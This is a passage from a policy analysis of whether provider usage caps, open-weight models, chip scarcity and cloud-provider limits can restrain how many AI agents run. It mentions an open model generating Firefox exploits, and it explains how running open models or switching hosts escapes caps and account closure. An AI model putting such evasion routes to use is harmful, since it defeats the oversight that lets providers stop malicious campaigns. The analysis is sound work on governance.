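The last row of the table shows the opposite trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Record scores came from larger models that reasoned for longer, and they used enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price per token. The range is rough, since only five to seven data points on each benchmark were records. List prices for top models have also risen. Epoch AI puts the price of output from GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, at $10 per million tokens, and the price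 for GPT-6 Astra is $50.

A user who always buys the newest model can therefore get fewer agent-hours under a fixed cap, but this doesn't mean the agents achieve less. Redwood Research argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they finish half the time, and that this share hasn't grown as the tasks got longer. At 3%, $200,000 buys work that would cost about $6.7 million if people did it, or about 67,000 hours at $100 an hour. Nobody has shown that the 3% holds outside the kinds of tasks METR measures, which are mostly software.

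The lag caused by a small budget also varies by subject. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that models held to a fixed cost per run had nearly stopped improving, and that about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. In competition mathematics, models limited to 10 cents a run took about three months to match what models had achieved at $1 a run. A tenfold budget cut therefore set models back only about three months in mathematics, whereas AISI's cybersecurity results imply a lag of about a year for a twentyfold cut.

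### Models without a provider's limit

All of these caps are set by companies that run a model on their own computers. An open-weight model is different because anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A user with enough hardware can then run the model without an account, so the developer can't count tokens, cap spending or close an account. Anthropic stopped the GTG-1002 campaign by closing accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines. A run budget still works, but only for users who choose to set one.

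Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through a provider. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open model in that field, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched in October 2026 the scores that the best closed models had reached in the spring. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue.

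If task length doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, an open model that lags six or seven months in cybersecurity can manage tasks a bit more than a third as long as the best closed models can. That gap matters to an attacker with a hard target but makes little difference against easier ones. In another October test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working one-click attacks on six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000. That is twice the monthly cap on a Start account, but someone who runs the model without a provider has no such cap.

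A closed model's usage limit can therefore keep a capability scarce for perhaps four to seven months after the model's release. After that, it mainly restrains people who prefer the closed model or don't want the trouble of running an open one, though that may still be most people.

### What it costs to run one

An open model's weights are free to download, but running the model costs money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 18 H100s.

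If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the 18 cost $54 an hour whether they serve one agent or many, so a person with one agent would pay four times what the worked example costs on Opus 5.5. With five agents sharing the chips and running at the same pace, hosting would be cheaper per agent. Self-hosting is therefore of little use to a small user who wants to avoid a $500 cap, but very useful to a group that wants to run many agents nonstop. Everyone else could use smaller open models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

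Most users of open models pay a hosting company by the token. Each company can set its own limits, but several may host the same model, so a customer refused by one can go to another. *The Price of Progress* argues that this competition keeps prices close to the cost of the hardware, which makes them a rough guide to what efficient hosting costs.

*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) lists DeepSeek's own peak prices for its V4 Pro model on 23 September 2026 as $1.32 per million fresh input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. At those prices, the worked example would cost about $29 an hour with nothing cached, compared with $90 on Opus 5.5. If DeepSeek charged a tenth of the input price for cached text, as most closed providers do, the hourly cost would be about $4.85, a little over a third of the Opus cost with caching. The same $200,000 would then keep about 57 agents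 running, and the customer would be free to spend more.

### Whether hardware becomes the limit

Agents need chips that somebody owns, so hardware may limit them even where no provider does. Chips have been scarce. Activant Capital (2026), an investment firm with an interest in the sector, reported that AI infrastructure companies described themselves as "compute starved" in early 2026. Epoch AI notes that chip output grows only if every supplier in the chain expands together, and that in 2025 demand for AI chips also pushed up prices for phones, cars and games consoles, which use memory from the same companies. Zhu's index stopped falling in the months when Anthropic rationed its subscribers' peak-hour use. Scarcity might be the reason, but Zhu's data aren't enough to tell.

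Available estimates nevertheless suggest that existing hardware could support a very large number of agents. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. It combined reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models with figures on ChatGPT's use to get about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. At a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, a person produces about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. In METR's software tests, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

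The same figures give a rough number of agents per chip. Nineteen trillion tokens a day across 480,000 chips is about 40 million per chip. The agent in the worked example writes 4.3 million tokens a day, so one chip could serve about nine such agents. That is closer to a ceiling than an average, because it leaves out the work of reading each agent's long record and the memory needed to hold it.

In a newer estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Epoch AI says the agents could outnumber workers in the United States.

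Other estimates depend even more on assumptions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 one leading company will use 6% of its computing resources to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) is more sceptical, and stresses that a digital employee would have to think and act continuously all day. In today's sessions the agent spends most of its time waiting for the human's next command, so an estimate based on them would overstate how many full-time workers each chip can support.

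Electricity also limits how many agents can run. Based on its chip count and power, SpaceX's Colossus 1 uses about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so an agent needs at least 150 watts if nine share a chip. Thirty-three million agents would need about 5,000 megawatts, the size of one agreement Anthropic has signed with Google and Broadcom. The industry is building towards far more agents than a usage cap would normally be meant to allow. In March, Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Nvidia expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from its newest AI chips through 2027.

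A shortage of chips is also a poor restraint on harmful use. It limits how many agents the world can run, but the chips go to whoever pays most. A few hundred agents doing something harmful would need a few dozen chips at the rate above, and perhaps several times that in practice, so scarcity would make them more expensive to run without preventing them. More agents don't always do proportionally more work, either. Epoch AI's Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by how well people or programs can divide their work and combine the results.

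### Limits at compute providers

If neither model providers nor scarcity can limit how much people use open models, only the companies that rent out chips are left to do it. They could limit how many chip-hours an unverified customer can buy, much as Anthropic sets low limits for new accounts, and combine this with the identity checks proposed for cloud customers. This limit would apply to both open and closed models.

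It would also cover computing power that the best-known AI companies don't control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, in which case their limits would cover more of the total.

A cap on computation would loosen more slowly than a cap on dollars, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To exclude those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose providers compete on price, and divided out the improvement in hardware. They found that the computation needed for a given score fell roughly threefold each year. A fixed allowance of computation would therefore cover about three times as much of the same work each year, and a regulator who wanted it to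 stay equally strict would have to cut it by two thirds annually. A cap on the number of chips would loosen faster than a cap on computation, since each new generation of chips can do more computation.

The cloud company would know even less than a model provider about what the agents do, because it sees chips in use but may not see the prompts or the answers. Small jobs would be very hard to notice. One of the Firefox attacks, if the whole $1,000 were spent on chips at $3 an hour, would use about 330 chip-hours, or two weeks on a single chip. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop a student's research project. A higher limit would restrict only large groups of agents, whose owners could use several cloud companies or buy the hardware themselves.
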